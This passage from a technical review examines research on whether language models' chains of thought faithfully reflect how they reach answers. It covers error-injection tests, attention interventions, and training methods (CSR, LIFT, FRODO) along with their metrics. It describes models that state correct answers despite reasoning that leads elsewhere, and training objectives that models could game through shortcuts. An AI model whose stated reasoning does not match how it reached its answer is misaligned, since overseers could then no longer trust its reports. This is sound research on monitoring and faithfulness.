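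Garcia presents part of the work as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' method, but the procedures differ. In Lanham's mistake test, the model writes the rest of the chain itself, so the original answer line no longer appears. The criticism therefore applies mainly to tests in which the model reads a finished chain.

Tests on finished chains may also understate how much a model relies on the steps while writing them. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong last line over correct steps, but it had needed its own steps to get to an answer. When Garcia interrupted its reasoning and asked for an answer, it was right in 2% of cases after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% after its full chain.

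### Harder tasks and the use of injected errors

Letting the model continue from the edit avoids a leftover answer line. Jia and Mu took chains that had led to correct answers, altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, cut off everything after it, and had the model continue. On GSM8K they changed a number or an operation. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they used five kinds of sentence, including a confident assertion of a wrong answer and a false analogy.

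A simple rule and a language model distinguished continuations that corrected the error from those that silently bypassed it. They classified continuations that ended with a wrong answer as error propagation.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy before the edit (%) | Silent bypass (%) | Self-correction (%) | Error propagation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
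| | MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 55.3 | 79.7 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| | MMLU | 40.8 | 7.5 | 29.8 | 62.8 |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 38.5 | 83.9 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
| | MMLU | 52.4 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 2.7 |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2 | 41.0 | 42.3 | 16.8 |

Every original answer was correct, so a wrong answer after the edit is a changed answer, and the last column measures sensitivity. For Gemma and Llama, it rises as the questions get harder. The DeepSeek model, which learned from the output of a larger reasoning model, propagated far fewer errors. A test that counts changed answers as evidence of faithfulness would rate it as less faithful than Llama, but it may just be better at checking steps.

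The split between bypass and self-correction is unreliable, as its dependence on the labelling instructions already suggested. Two people relabelled 500 of Gemma's continuations and labelled 86 of the 119 published self-corrections as bypasses. They agreed with the published labels on error propagation in 96% of cases, but less often on BIG-Bench Hard, where the automatic scoring had marked some correct answers as wrong. In a random subset of 60, they found error propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with the published 44%. This was still higher than on MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (none), so error propagation still rises with difficulty, but probably less steeply than the table shows.

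To check whether the models had used the injected content, Jia and Mu measured the share of words found only in the altered step that reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K, the share was 38% when the error propagated and 27% when the model bypassed it. The corresponding shares were 3.8% and 1.9% on MMLU, and 1.7% and 0.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. The share was higher on all three benchmarks when the error propagated, but this is modest evidence that the models used the content, because a model can repeat a word without reasoning from it.

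A comparison between kinds of edit is more persuasive. On multistep arithmetic, changed numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases, while misleading sentences did so in only 18.6%. On two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, changed numbers had slightly less effect than misleading sentences. If Gemma had been reacting to damage in general, changed numbers should have had a large effect on all three tasks. They did so only where the numbers were part of the calculation, which suggests that Gemma was following the content of the reasoning.

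The size of a numerical error made little difference. In multistep arithmetic, adding one to a number led to a wrong answer in 68% of cases, and doubling the number and adding three did so in 65%. Yee and colleagues, by contrast, had found that models recovered more often from larger errors. Their models were stronger and their problems easier, so the models may have been better able to notice an implausible number.

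Jia and Mu also found that Llama reacted to the form of inserted sentences. When they inserted sentences into its GSM8K chains stating that a wrong number was definitively the answer, 97.7% of the continuations were empty. Llama treated the sentence as the end of its solution and stopped. The scoring counted these cases as error propagation, but Jia and Mu left them out of their main figures because stopping does not show that the model used the claim. Among the sentence edits on Gemma, confident assertions of a wrong answer had the largest effect, at 37%, and contradictions of a factual premise had the smallest, at 19%. This fits Garcia's finding that stated answers have an unusually strong influence.

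Jia and Mu concede that no model would spontaneously write most of these sentences. They defend the edits by arguing that deployed models increasingly read steps they did not write, such as tool outputs, retrieved documents and the work of other models. Text the model did not write is the right material for testing whether injected errors change an answer. It is less suitable for testing whether a model uses the steps it writes itself, and there it would be better to have the model write the alternative step.

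### When the edit changes the computation

Even an accurate measurement of how a model responds to an edit may not describe what the model does without one. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on additions of two three-digit numbers. They used 256 chains in a fixed format based on the model's own writing. To add 111 and 435, for instance, a chain splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5, then continues "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541".

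The number 511 appears twice, as the result of one sum and the start of the next. If the model relies on the nearer copy, changing it to 611 should make the model write 641 instead of 541. This happened in only 21.1% of the chains. Changing only the earlier copy had an effect in 9.4%. Changing both had an effect in every chain, even though it left a plain error in the text, "111 + 400 = 611". So the model reliably used the wrong number when both copies agreed, but usually didn't when they conflicted.

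The low figure for a single change could mean that the model rarely uses the nearer copy in ordinary runs. Kang and colleagues propose that the model ordinarily uses this copy but stops when an edit makes the copy look wrong. To distinguish these explanations, they intervened on attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position in a text draws on each earlier position. They recorded attention patterns while the model read unedited chains for other additions, then forced the model to use these patterns while it read an edited chain.

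| Attention while reading the edited chain | Chains in which the model wrote the implied number (%) |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust to the edit | 21.1 |
| Fixed to patterns from unedited chains | 73.3 |
| Fixed to patterns from other edited chains | 14.7 |

The model used the altered number more than three times as often when its attention was fixed to the patterns from an ordinary run. Patterns from other edited chains produced no such increase, so fixing attention cannot by itself explain the result. The edit probably caused the model to shift its attention away from the altered number.

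A model processes text through a sequence of layers. In a further experiment, Kang and colleagues replaced the model's internal values for the number at one layer at a time, leaving the text unchanged. Replacements in the middle layers led to the implied number far more often than replacements in the earliest ones. Early layers may therefore check the number against its surroundings, so that the model does not detect a change made after the check. Replacements in late layers had little effect, probably because the model had already computed the next number.

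Kang and colleagues conclude that an edit can alter the causal relation it is meant to measure. Their evidence is good, but only for a narrow case. The model can do three-digit addition without writing steps, so it has another way to reach the sum, which it would lack on a harder problem. The pattern was also weaker at most other steps in the chain. Imposing attention patterns from another problem is also an intervention, and it might make the model use a number more than it otherwise would. The 73.3% result shows that 21.1% is probably too low, but it does not estimate how often the model relies on the step in ordinary runs.

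Kang and colleagues read 60 continuations in which the model was free to keep reasoning after an edit had introduced an error. The model explicitly corrected the error in 73% of them and carried it through to the final answer in 3%. In 10%, it added an unnecessary step that brought the sum back to the correct total, such as subtracting 325 after adding 500. In the remaining 13%, it calculated a wrong total and then stated the correct one. In these last two groups, the model seems to have been justifying an answer it had already reached, though the edit had changed the course of its reasoning, so these cases don't show that it would have rationalised in the same way without the edit.

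In this model, the ability to recognise a step it would not have written lowered sensitivity. Kang and colleagues suggest that this happened because training rewarded correct answers and so taught the model to reach them despite errors in its reasoning. Penalising unchanged answers would reverse that incentive, and the same ability could then raise sensitivity.

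## Training that penalises an unchanged answer

Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR) is a training method that penalises a language model for keeping its answer after an edit breaks its reasoning. In *Counterfactual Sensitivity for Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) assume that a model that relies on its reasoning should change its answer when that reasoning is broken. They train the model to do this and treat the change as evidence of reliance. But a model can also change its answer because it has detected the damage. Judging whether CSR produces reliance therefore requires knowing which behaviour the penalty encourages and whether the later tests could distinguish reliance from damage detection.

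### One training step

Shihab and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem about a girl called Jessie, who has 20 dollars and buys four packs of crayons at 2 dollars each. The question asks how much money she has left. A training step on this problem would go as follows:

1. The model writes a chain of thought that ends with "20 - 8 = 12" and answers 12. The ordinary part of the loss rewards it for giving the correct answer a high probability.
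2. An editor changes the chain, for example by swapping the minus sign for a plus. Everything else stays in place, so the chain now ends with "20 + 8 = 12".
3. A verifier checks that the original chain was valid and that the edited one is not. An edit that fails this check has no effect on the loss.
4. The model reads the question with the edited chain and assigns new probabilities to the possible answers.
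5. The loss falls in proportion to the distance between the old probabilities and the new ones.

Let P be the model's probabilities over answers with the intact chain r, P′ its probabilities with the edited chain r′, and y the correct answer to question q. Training minimises

−log p(y | q, r) − λ · KL(P ‖ P′).

KL(P ‖ P′) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all answers a of P(a) log(P(a)/P′(a)). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the edited chain lowers the probability of the answers that P favoured. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shihab and colleagues settled on 0.5 because larger values reduced accuracy without much further gain.

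The verifier depends on the task. For short Python programs, an edit counts only if it makes at least one unit test fail. For formal logic, a program applies the rules one after another and checks whether the conclusion still follows. Such a program could also derive what does follow from the edited steps, but CSR uses it only to confirm that the chain is now invalid.

The simpler of the two kinds of editor picks an operator at random and swaps it for its opposite. The other is a small neural network that learns which edits to make. Its reward is the divergence an edit produces, minus a penalty for the edit's length. This editor is therefore trained to find edits that shift the answer, while the model is trained to let edits shift it. Neither is rewarded for reaching the answer that the edited reasoning implies.

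### What the penalty rewards

Suppose the crayon problem has ten possible answers. With the intact chain, the model gives 12 a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 1/90. If it accepts the plus sign and adds the numbers, it should answer 28. The table compares that answer with other possible responses.

| Response to "20 + 8 = 12" | Divergence (nats) | Change in the loss at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
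| Keeps 0.9 on 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves the 0.9 to 28, the implied answer | 3.91 | −1.95 |
| Moves the 0.9 to 5, an arbitrary answer | 3.91 | −1.95 |
| Gives all ten answers 0.1 | 1.76 | −0.88 |

Moving the 0.9 to another answer swaps it with that answer's 1/90. The divergence is therefore (0.9 − 1/90) ln 81, or about 3.91 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), whichever answer receives the 0.9. Spreading the probability evenly gets less than half the reward, but still more than keeping the answer.

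Real answers rarely start with equal probabilities, and the penalty can then slightly favour the arbitrary answer. Suppose that the intact chain gives 12 a probability of 0.9, gives 28 a probability of 0.05 because the model sometimes confuses plus and minus, and divides the remaining 0.05 equally among the other eight answers. After the edit, the model puts 0.91 on one new answer and 0.01 on each of the rest. The divergence is 3.88 if the new answer is 28 and 4.08 if it is an arbitrary answer such as 5. This is because the model reduces its penalty by lowering every probability that the intact chain had raised, including that of 28.

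The reward also has no upper limit. Every tenfold cut in the probability of 12 adds about 2.07 nats, regardless of which other answers gain that probability. Shihab and colleagues smooth the calculation when a probability is close to zero.

They also tried an objective that pushed the model towards an even spread over all answers after an edit. This was also effective at making answers change, even though an even spread contains no information about what the edited step implies. They rejected the objective because it reduced accuracy more than the KL version did, and they give no scores for it. Still, the result shows that training a model only to be uncertain after an edit can raise its measured sensitivity.

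An objective that rewards reliance has to specify the answer that the chain implies. *SCOTT* (2023) does this by training a model to produce the wrong answer that an altered chain leads to. With the probabilities in the table, its loss would be 0.11 for moving to 28 and 4.50 for moving to 5.

The ordinary part of CSR's loss scores the answer only when the chain is intact, so it does not specify which answer should follow a broken chain. To do well on both parts, a model has to give the correct answer after an intact chain and some other answer after a broken one. It could do this either by following the steps or by recognising broken chains.

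CSR could plausibly still tend to produce reliance. A model can detect that "20 + 8 = 12" is false by adding 20 and 8, which also gives it 28 as an alternative. Giving 28 may be the easiest way to avoid the penalty. But the model could instead detect the error from the words "have left" in the question, which call for subtraction, without computing a new number.

The argument is also weaker for edits to earlier steps. If "4 * 2 = 8" becomes "4 / 2 = 8", the edited operation implies that Jessie has spent 2 dollars and has 18 left. But the chain still contains "20 - 8 = 12", so a model that answered 18 would have to redo a calculation already completed in the text. Any other changed answer would avoid the penalty equally well and take less work.

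### The reported gains

The main measure, Counterfactual Outcome Sensitivity (COS), is the sensitivity measure defined earlier, restricted to questions that the model first got right. It is the share of those questions on which an edit to the chain changes the answer. Shihab and colleagues state that COS uses the same type of edit as the training.

In the latest revision, from January 2026, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) changed the paper's title to *Causal Consistency Regularization* and described the measure differently. They now write in the abstract that COS measures "how appropriately answers change under logical perturbations". "Appropriately" suggests that the new answer matters, but the formula in the September 2025 version counts any change. In the new abstract, they still describe a penalty for giving the original answer, with no reward for a particular new one.

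The gains on this measure are very large. The next table gives COS on GSM8K, questions that combine facts from several documents (HotpotQA), formal deduction (ProofWriter) and Python programming (MBPP).

| Question set | Standard fine-tuning (%) | CSR with random swaps (%) | CSR with the learned editor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 |
| HotpotQA | 25.1 | 59.8 | 84.6 |
| ProofWriter | 19.8 | 58.3 | 82.3 |
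| MBPP | 18.5 | 56.7 | 79.2 |

The GSM8K experiments used Llama-2-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Its accuracy was 81.3% after standard fine-tuning and 80.5% after CSR.

The learned editor adds 22 to 25 points to COS, which Shihab and colleagues take as evidence that good edits matter. The comparison is hard to interpret because the editor's reward is closely related to COS. Removing the divergence from that reward lowered COS by 12.2 points on average. An editor that has learned which edits change answers will train the model to react to those edits and will also produce a harder training set, and COS cannot separate the two effects.

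Shihab and colleagues' data are open to doubt because they give two differing accounts of the GSM8K experiment with Llama-2-13B. Both report a final COS of 85.1% and an accuracy of 80.5%. In one, the training uses single random swaps and the standard model scores 15.7%. In the other, the training uses the learned editor, the standard model scores 22.4%, and random swaps reach only 61.2%. The results for random swaps conflict unless some other part of the set-up changed.

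Akter and colleagues still report an improvement of up to 70 percentage points over standard fine-tuning and process supervision, which trains a model on reasoning steps that people have marked as correct. The discrepancy affects this main claim, because the gain is about 70 points with the lower baseline of 15.7% but about 63 points with 22.4%. The gain over process supervision was 30 to 33 points on arithmetic, logic and planning problems.

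The baseline accuracy of 81.3% is also surprising. Meta originally reported that Llama 2 scored 28.7% on GSM8K with 13 billion parameters and 56.8% with 70 billion, both with eight worked examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on the 7,473 training problems should help the smaller model a good deal, but a score almost 25 points above the larger model's is hard to believe without additional training data or some overlap with the test problems. An inflated accuracy would not by itself invalidate the rise in COS, since the same model serves as the baseline, but this doubt makes independent replication more important. Shihab and colleagues print short code excerpts and promise to release the full code on acceptance.

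### Whether the model learned a shortcut

Shihab and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence against the possibility that CSR teaches a brittle rule, such as changing the answer whenever an operator changes. The evidence also has to exclude the contradiction rule, the more capable shortcut described earlier, in which a model abandons its answer whenever it detects an error in the chain. A model that followed this rule would get a perfect COS without relying on the edited step.

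The best evidence that the training taught something worthwhile comes from paraphrases. A second language model reworded the chains without changing their meaning, and the researchers recorded how often the answer stayed the same. Subtracting this share from 100% gives the rate of changed answers, which can be compared with COS. For GSM8K and the smaller Llama-2-7B, the figures are:

| Training | Answers changed by a paraphrase (%) | Answers changed by an operator swap (%) |
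|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 21.8 | 21.3 |
| Process supervision | 14.6 | 55.7 |
| CSR | 7.5 | 88.6 |

The standard model reacted to swapped operators no more often than to harmless rewording, so its score of 21.3% may be entirely due to instability. The CSR model almost always distinguished the two kinds of edit, so it doesn't change its answer after every edit and is unlikely to be simply reacting to unfamiliar wording. It may still be following the contradiction rule, because a good paraphrase introduces no contradiction. A HotpotQA test in which researchers inserted distracting sentences has the same limitation. Answers stayed the same in 91.8% of cases after CSR and 71.4% after standard fine-tuning.

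Another argument relies on differences between operators. After CSR, swapping plus and minus changed 85.7% of answers, and swapping multiplication and division changed 91.2%. Shihab and colleagues see this difference as a sign of nuanced understanding, since swapping multiplication and division usually has a larger numerical effect. But "4 / 2 = 8" may simply be easier to recognise as false than a sum with a wrong sign, in which case the contradiction rule would produce the same pattern.

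A stronger test uses kinds of edits that were not used in training. The researchers trained on edits that changed arithmetic operators or swapped names, then tested on other kinds.

| Question set | Edits in training | Edits in the test | Standard COS (%) | CSR COS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Arithmetic operators | Comparison signs | 12.3 | 71.4 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic operators | Quantifiers such as "all" and "some" | 8.7 | 64.2 |
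| HotpotQA | Swapped entities | "Before" and "after" | 15.6 | 76.8 |
| HotpotQA | Swapped entities | Causal connectors | 18.2 | 73.5 |

These results are good evidence that the CSR model did not just learn a rule about plus and minus signs, but they are weak evidence of reliance, and the GSM8K rows may even count against it. If "20 - 8 = 12" becomes "20 - 8 > 12", the line no longer states how much money Jessie has. If "she sold all the eggs" becomes "she sold some of the eggs", the chain implies no particular number. A model that follows the content would often have no new answer to give after such edits, but the CSR model gave a different answer in roughly two thirds of cases. A general reaction to flawed reasoning would explain this more easily than reliance would, although some of the edits may have implied a definite number.

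The effect was smaller when the model was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. A model trained on GSM8K scored 51.7% on AQuA, another set of mathematical problems, against 34.2% for the standard model. On three other pairs of training and test sets, the gain was between 17 and 21 points. Prompting alone had a similar effect, raising GPT-4's score on legal questions from 31.4% to 48.7% when the prompt included the principles of CSR. A prompt is very unlikely to have fundamentally changed how GPT-4 reaches its answers, so a gain of this size may mean only that the model is treating flawed text differently.

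Only the crayon problem provides evidence about which new answer the model gave. Given the step "20 + 8 = 12", the standard model answered 12 and the CSR model answered 28. The CSR model followed the altered step here, since a model that had merely detected a contradiction would be unlikely to produce 28. But this is one example, which the researchers selected to illustrate the method, and the edit is in the last step, where following it takes a single addition. GSM8K questions are open-ended, so a changed answer would rarely match the number implied by the edit by chance. The share of changed answers that matched it would therefore have been very informative.

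The standard model's answer is also less clearly wrong than Shihab and colleagues suggest. The edited final step still contains "= 12", so the model may have copied that result, as the small models in Garcia's experiments often did. It need not have ignored the step completely, as they conclude. The step supports 28 if the reader trusts the operation and 12 if the reader trusts the result. CSR trains the model to stop relying on the stated result, which is useful but different from training it to use reasoning it had previously ignored.

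The learned editor is part of the defence against gaming, because varied and plausible edits should be harder to recognise than random swaps. Shihab and colleagues compare four versions of the editor in a table, which gives numerical scores on the trained measure but only verbal ratings for resistance to gaming. Their appendix reports that 72% of the learned editor's changes fell on operators in the final step, compared with 30% for random edits. This partly undoes the protection of their original method, which randomised the position of the swap so that the model could not learn to attend only to the last equation.

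Shihab and colleagues' analysis of failures contains a more direct test, although they don't present it as one. In 15.2% of the GSM8K cases, the edit changed a token that had no causal role in the solution, so a model that relied on its steps should have kept its answer. The CSR model changed its answer in 47.3% of these cases. They regard this low score as a weakness of the method because COS counts every changed answer as a success.

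The process-supervised model changed its answer slightly more often after the same irrelevant edits, in 49.2% of cases, so that figure does not prove that CSR created the problem. When the edit hit a relevant operator, the process-supervised model changed its answer in 51.7% of cases, compared with 89.2% for the CSR model. CSR therefore made the model much more responsive to relevant edits and hardly affected its response to irrelevant ones. The CSR model distinguishes between edits more than a crude shortcut would allow, but it is not simply following the content of its reasoning, because it still changes nearly half its answers after irrelevant edits.

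Training with poor verifiers would be a good way to study this further. With a verifier whose precision was only 61.3%, many training edits would have left the reasoning valid, and the penalty would have taught the model to change its answer anyway. COS on GSM8K still reached 71.8%, and the researchers describe the 13-point loss as acceptable. But the comparison gives only COS and accuracy, not how often the model changes its answer after a harmless edit, which is the important measure if the model learns partly from such edits.

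Some results measure behaviour that CSR does not directly train. In self-consistency decoding, a model answers each question several times and the most common answer is used. This raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy from 81.3% to 84.1% after standard fine-tuning and from 80.5% to 85.7% after CSR. The larger gain suggests that CSR changed something about the chains the model writes for itself. However, the final accuracies differ by only 1.6 points, and a larger gain from voting can simply mean that errors vary more between attempts.

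Another result looks too good. Shihab and colleagues report that when the CSR model declined to answer the 10% of questions on which it was least confident, it got 89.3% of the rest right. If its overall accuracy was 80.5%, the highest possible figure is 80.5/0.9, or 89.4%, so almost every question it declined would have to be one it would have got wrong. On HotpotQA and ProofWriter, where overall accuracy was 77.2% and 76.1%, the figure would be impossible. The figure could be correct for a different model, but as it stands it is not good evidence that CSR improves a model's judgement.

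### The theorems

Shihab and colleagues also present mathematical results, including what they call a formal guarantee that CSR can eliminate reliance on spurious patterns. The results depend on assumptions that leave out the most important shortcut.

According to one theorem about imperfect editors and verifiers, the average training signal equals the share of edits that the verifier accepts multiplied by the average divergence that those edits produce. If the verifier accepts 90% of edits and each accepted edit produces a divergence of 3.91 nats, the average signal is 3.52 nats. This is true almost by definition, and it describes how strongly the training pushes the model, not what the model learns.

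Another theorem states that, under certain conditions, breaking the essential steps of a chain changes the model's answer probabilities at least as much as deleting any part of the chain does. A larger change in probability is still only greater sensitivity. The theorem also assumes that the edited words directly cause the answer. That is close to assuming that the model already relies on its reasoning, which is what the method is supposed to bring about. The researchers estimate that 94.2% of the operators they identified in simple arithmetic had a causal role, but only 65.1% in clinical text and 52.4% in open-ended stories.

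The guarantee against shortcuts applies to a model that can use either its reasoning or a shortcut, such as a keyword in the question. According to the guarantee, a strong enough penalty will make the model far more sensitive to the reasoning than to the keyword. The proof assumes that the keyword affects the answer equally whether the chain is intact or edited, and concludes that the penalty gives the model no incentive to adjust its use of the keyword.

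The conclusion does not follow. For example, a question might have two possible answers, the first with a probability of 0.9 given the intact chain and 0.1 given the edited one. The divergence is then 1.76 nats, and it falls to 1.72 if a keyword adds 0.01 to both probabilities. The keyword shifts both probabilities equally but still changes the penalty, so training can strengthen or weaken its influence. In this example, the penalty would favour using the keyword less, which is what the researchers want, but the proof does not show that this happens in general.

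A repaired proof would still not cover the contradiction rule. The theorem applies only to shortcuts with no causal connection to the edits, such as a keyword in the question, whereas the edit itself causes the contradiction. A model that checks its chain for contradictions is also highly sensitive to the text of its reasoning, so it would satisfy the theorem's conclusion even if its new answers had nothing to do with the content of the steps.

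## Training on disrupted and counterfactual reasoning

CSR penalises a model for keeping its answer after an edit but doesn't specify what the new answer should be. LIFT and FRODO also train models on altered chains. LIFT replaces a step with an irrelevant fact, which doesn't imply any answer to the question, and selects its training examples only by how much the model's confidence in its original answer fell. FRODO, an earlier method, uses a chain that supports a particular wrong answer and trains the model to give that answer, so it can reward reliance directly.

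### An irrelevant fact in place of a step

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, wanted to make reasoning more faithful without human annotation. The first version of their paper called the method FRIT and trained on pairs of preferred and rejected chains. The current version trains on single chains, produced as follows:

1. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer.
2. For a given step, a program finds a fact from a similar domain in a collection of about 350,000. Around 250,000 of these come from Wikidata, a public database, and include facts such as "Tokyo is the capital of Japan". The others are equations such as "105 + 106 equals 211".
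3. The model rewords the fact in the style of the step, and the reworded fact takes the step's place.
4. The model writes the rest of the reasoning again from that point.
5. The step's score is the fall in the log-probability of the original answer.

If a is the original answer, r the original chain and r′ the chain with the fact and its new continuation, the score is

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′).

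This score is the relative drop that Resck and colleagues also report. The training set includes only chains that score between 0.5, where the original answer has become about 1.6 times less likely, and 8, where it has become about 3,000 times less likely. The lower limit selects replacements that disrupted the reasoning, and the upper one presumably removes chains that collapsed altogether. Fine-tuning uses 1,000 examples and takes about ten minutes.

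Swaroop and colleagues append the correct answer to each disrupted chain, whatever the chain leads to. In the television problem, suppose that "105 + 106 equals 211" replaces the step with the 24%, and the model then reasons to 21.1%. The training example would contain this reasoning followed by the correct answer, 7.2%. The loss weights the words of the reasoning and the words of the answer separately, and a parameter, λ, sets the balance. The weight on the reasoning trains the model to continue as it did after the disruption, and the weight on the answer protects its accuracy. The discussion attributes to λ = 0.5 some figures that the table lists under λ = 1.0, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the value.

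This is a strange way to teach reliance, because neither part of the loss rewards an answer for following from the reasoning steps. The answer part rewards the model for reaching 7.2% after reasoning that leads to 21.1%, which is close to what Yee and colleagues counted as unfaithful recovery. The reasoning part rewards the model for imitating reasoning that went wrong because of an irrelevant sentence.

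Under the rewording prompt in the first version, the model must keep the fact's meaning and also contradict the original step, but an unrelated fact can rarely do both. In one of the prompt's examples, a sentence about a research team analysing samples becomes "Tomorrow, the Moon will orbit the Earth." This is true, contradicts nothing and makes little sense as a step, yet Swaroop and colleagues describe the rewritten steps as coherent in context but factually incorrect. A model that prioritised the contradiction might instead write a false version of the original step, which could imply a new answer. LIFT's edits may therefore include both unrelated facts and false versions of the original steps, but LIFT scores them all the same way.

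### Lost information or a foreign sentence

When the replacement is irrelevant, the score combines the effect of losing the information in the original step with the effect of adding a sentence that doesn't belong. Suppose a fact about Tokyo replaces the step containing the 24% figure. One model might have relied on that step for the figure, so its probability for 7.2% falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Another might still get the figure from the question but become less certain because the chain looks broken, and its probability also falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Both score ln 3, or about 1.10. Checking which answer gained the lost probability wouldn't separate the two effects, since the edited chain doesn't imply an answer to compare it with.

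Rewriting the rest of the chain adds noise because sampled continuations vary. A few large drops can also strongly affect the average log-probability. If a continuation that goes wrong lowers the original answer's log-probability by 5.8, and one that goes right leaves it unchanged, an average drop of 0.58 means that 10% of continuations went wrong, and an average drop of 1.33 means that 23% did. Those averages match the published results for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, so the rise from 0.58 to 1.33 could come from a moderate increase in continuations that go wrong.

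| Training | Average score | Fall in the original answer's probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before LIFT | 0.58 | 1.8-fold | 0.90 |
| LIFT | 1.33 | 3.8-fold | 0.87 |
| LIFT without answer supervision | 3.14 | 23-fold | 0.39 |

Training only on the disrupted reasoning (third row) raised the score more than fivefold but left the model with 39% accuracy, possibly because it learned to imitate derailed chains. This does not prove that the smaller gain in the second row has the same cause, but it shows that a much worse reasoner can get a much better score. A developer who selected models by this score alone would choose the third-row model.

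The scores are hard to interpret. In one published chain about a funeral, all three steps score about 3.0, so each replacement made the answer about 20 times less likely. If the conclusion needs all three premises, similar scores would be a sign of well-connected reasoning, since losing any premise would undermine it. But a model that reacts in the same way to every foreign sentence would also produce similar scores. This alarm explanation fits the scores slightly better. The model continues writing after a replacement with the question still in view, so it should recover some premises more easily than others, which would make the scores unequal if they reflected dependence on the premises. Three scores from one chain are not enough to decide between the explanations.

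Swaroop and colleagues answer doubts about their measure by noting that two other scores also rose. The static score replaces a step in the same way but leaves all later steps unchanged. This removes the noise from rewriting the later steps, but the foreign sentence is still there, so the score is not an independent check on whether the model is reacting to such sentences. The unchanged final steps may also still contain the answer, a weakness that Garcia's experiments exposed. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that if the model calculates the answer in the last step, changing an earlier step has little or no effect on the static score.

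The truncation score is better evidence. It comes from the early-answering test and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls when the chain is cut short. Truncation adds no foreign text, which is why Swaroop and colleagues use it to check for distribution shift. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's truncation score rose from 3.47 to 4.66, which would be hard to explain if the model had merely learned to react to irrelevant facts. Greater confidence after the full chain is also an unlikely explanation. Log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so greater confidence alone could produce the rise of 1.19 only if the original model had given its own answers a typical probability of about 0.30 or less, which would be surprising for a model that gets 90% right.

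The rise could still have causes other than reliance. Training may have changed where in the chain the answer appears. If a model stops stating intermediate results early, or adds sentences restating the problem, more of the cut-off points fall before the decisive calculation and the average goes up. The model may also have become less likely to answer before the chain is complete, because every training example places the answer after a complete chain. A truncated chain has no implied answer either, so the score can show that the model needs the missing text, but not that it draws the right conclusion from it.

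The agreement between the scores is some evidence that LIFT changed more than the model's reaction to one kind of sentence, and Swaroop and colleagues claim little more than that. They concede that all three scores are proxies and that a model fine-tuned with LIFT "could appear more faithful than it is", a sensible warning that also applies to their own results. For safety-critical uses, they recommend human review or an independent test of faithfulness.

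### FRODO trains towards the implied answer

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) introduced FRODO, which uses one small model to generate the reasoning and another to answer from it. The first model is trained to prefer correct chains over irrelevant chains and counterfactual ones, which support a different answer. For example, one question is whether members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the United States. The counterfactual chain, which implies that they can, is that the party is registered there and that people living in England can vote in American elections.

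The reader's training decides whether the answer depends on the chain. Let y be the correct answer, r a correct chain, r′ a counterfactual chain and y′ the answer that r′ implies. Training combines three losses, each with its own weight:

- −log p(y | q, r) rewards the correct answer after the correct chain.
- −log p(y′ | q, r′) rewards the implied answer after the counterfactual chain.
- max(0, 1 − [h(y | q, r) − h(y | q, r′)]) rewards a lower score for the correct answer after the counterfactual chain than after the correct one. Here h is the model's raw score for an answer, before conversion to a probability.

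The paper prints the third loss with a plus sign in front of the bracketed difference. Taken literally, the plus sign would reward a model for favouring the correct answer more after the wrong chain. This is probably a misprint, since the surrounding text describes the opposite aim. In the intended form, the loss falls to zero once the difference reaches 1, so increasing the difference further has no effect on the loss. CSR's penalty has no such limit.

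The third loss alone would reward only sensitivity, because it doesn't depend on which answer replaces y. The second loss makes FRODO stricter. For example, one question in OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, is where the circulatory system brings oxygen from, and the options are the brain, the feet, the stomach area and the chest. If a counterfactual chain placed the lungs in the stomach area, a model would have to choose the stomach area to do well on the second loss. The contradiction rule, under which a model abandons its answer after detecting an error, would not be enough, because a model that switched to the feet would do badly.

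On yes/no questions, the stricter target disappears. If "yes" and "no" share all the probability, then p(y′ | q, r′) = 1 − p(y | q, r′), and the second loss becomes

−log(1 − p(y | q, r′)).

This simply penalises keeping the original answer, and a model can avoid the penalty by recognising an edit. Two of FRODO's four main question sets, StrategyQA and QuaRel, have only two options per question. StrategyQA asks yes/no questions, such as the one about the Green Party, and QuaRel asks how one quantity affects another. On these sets, a reader model could learn to recognise the style of counterfactual chains and reverse its answer.

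Another weakness is that the chain may contain the answer it implies. Paul and colleagues observe that the reasoning in their multiple-choice data often contains the answer, and that ordinary fine-tuning taught models to copy it. One chain in the QuaRel data ends by saying that the cars that "weighed less moved faster", and "weighed less" is the correct option. A counterfactual version could end with "weighed more" instead. Garcia found that small models often repeat a wrong final statement even after correct reasoning. FRODO may therefore reward copying on these questions as much as following an argument.

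### Chains written by language models

Both losses depend on the chains supporting the labels they are given in training. Paul and colleagues took correct chains that GPT-3 had written for earlier research and prompted a language model to write the counterfactual ones, two for each training question. Some of the examples printed in the paper don't support their labels.

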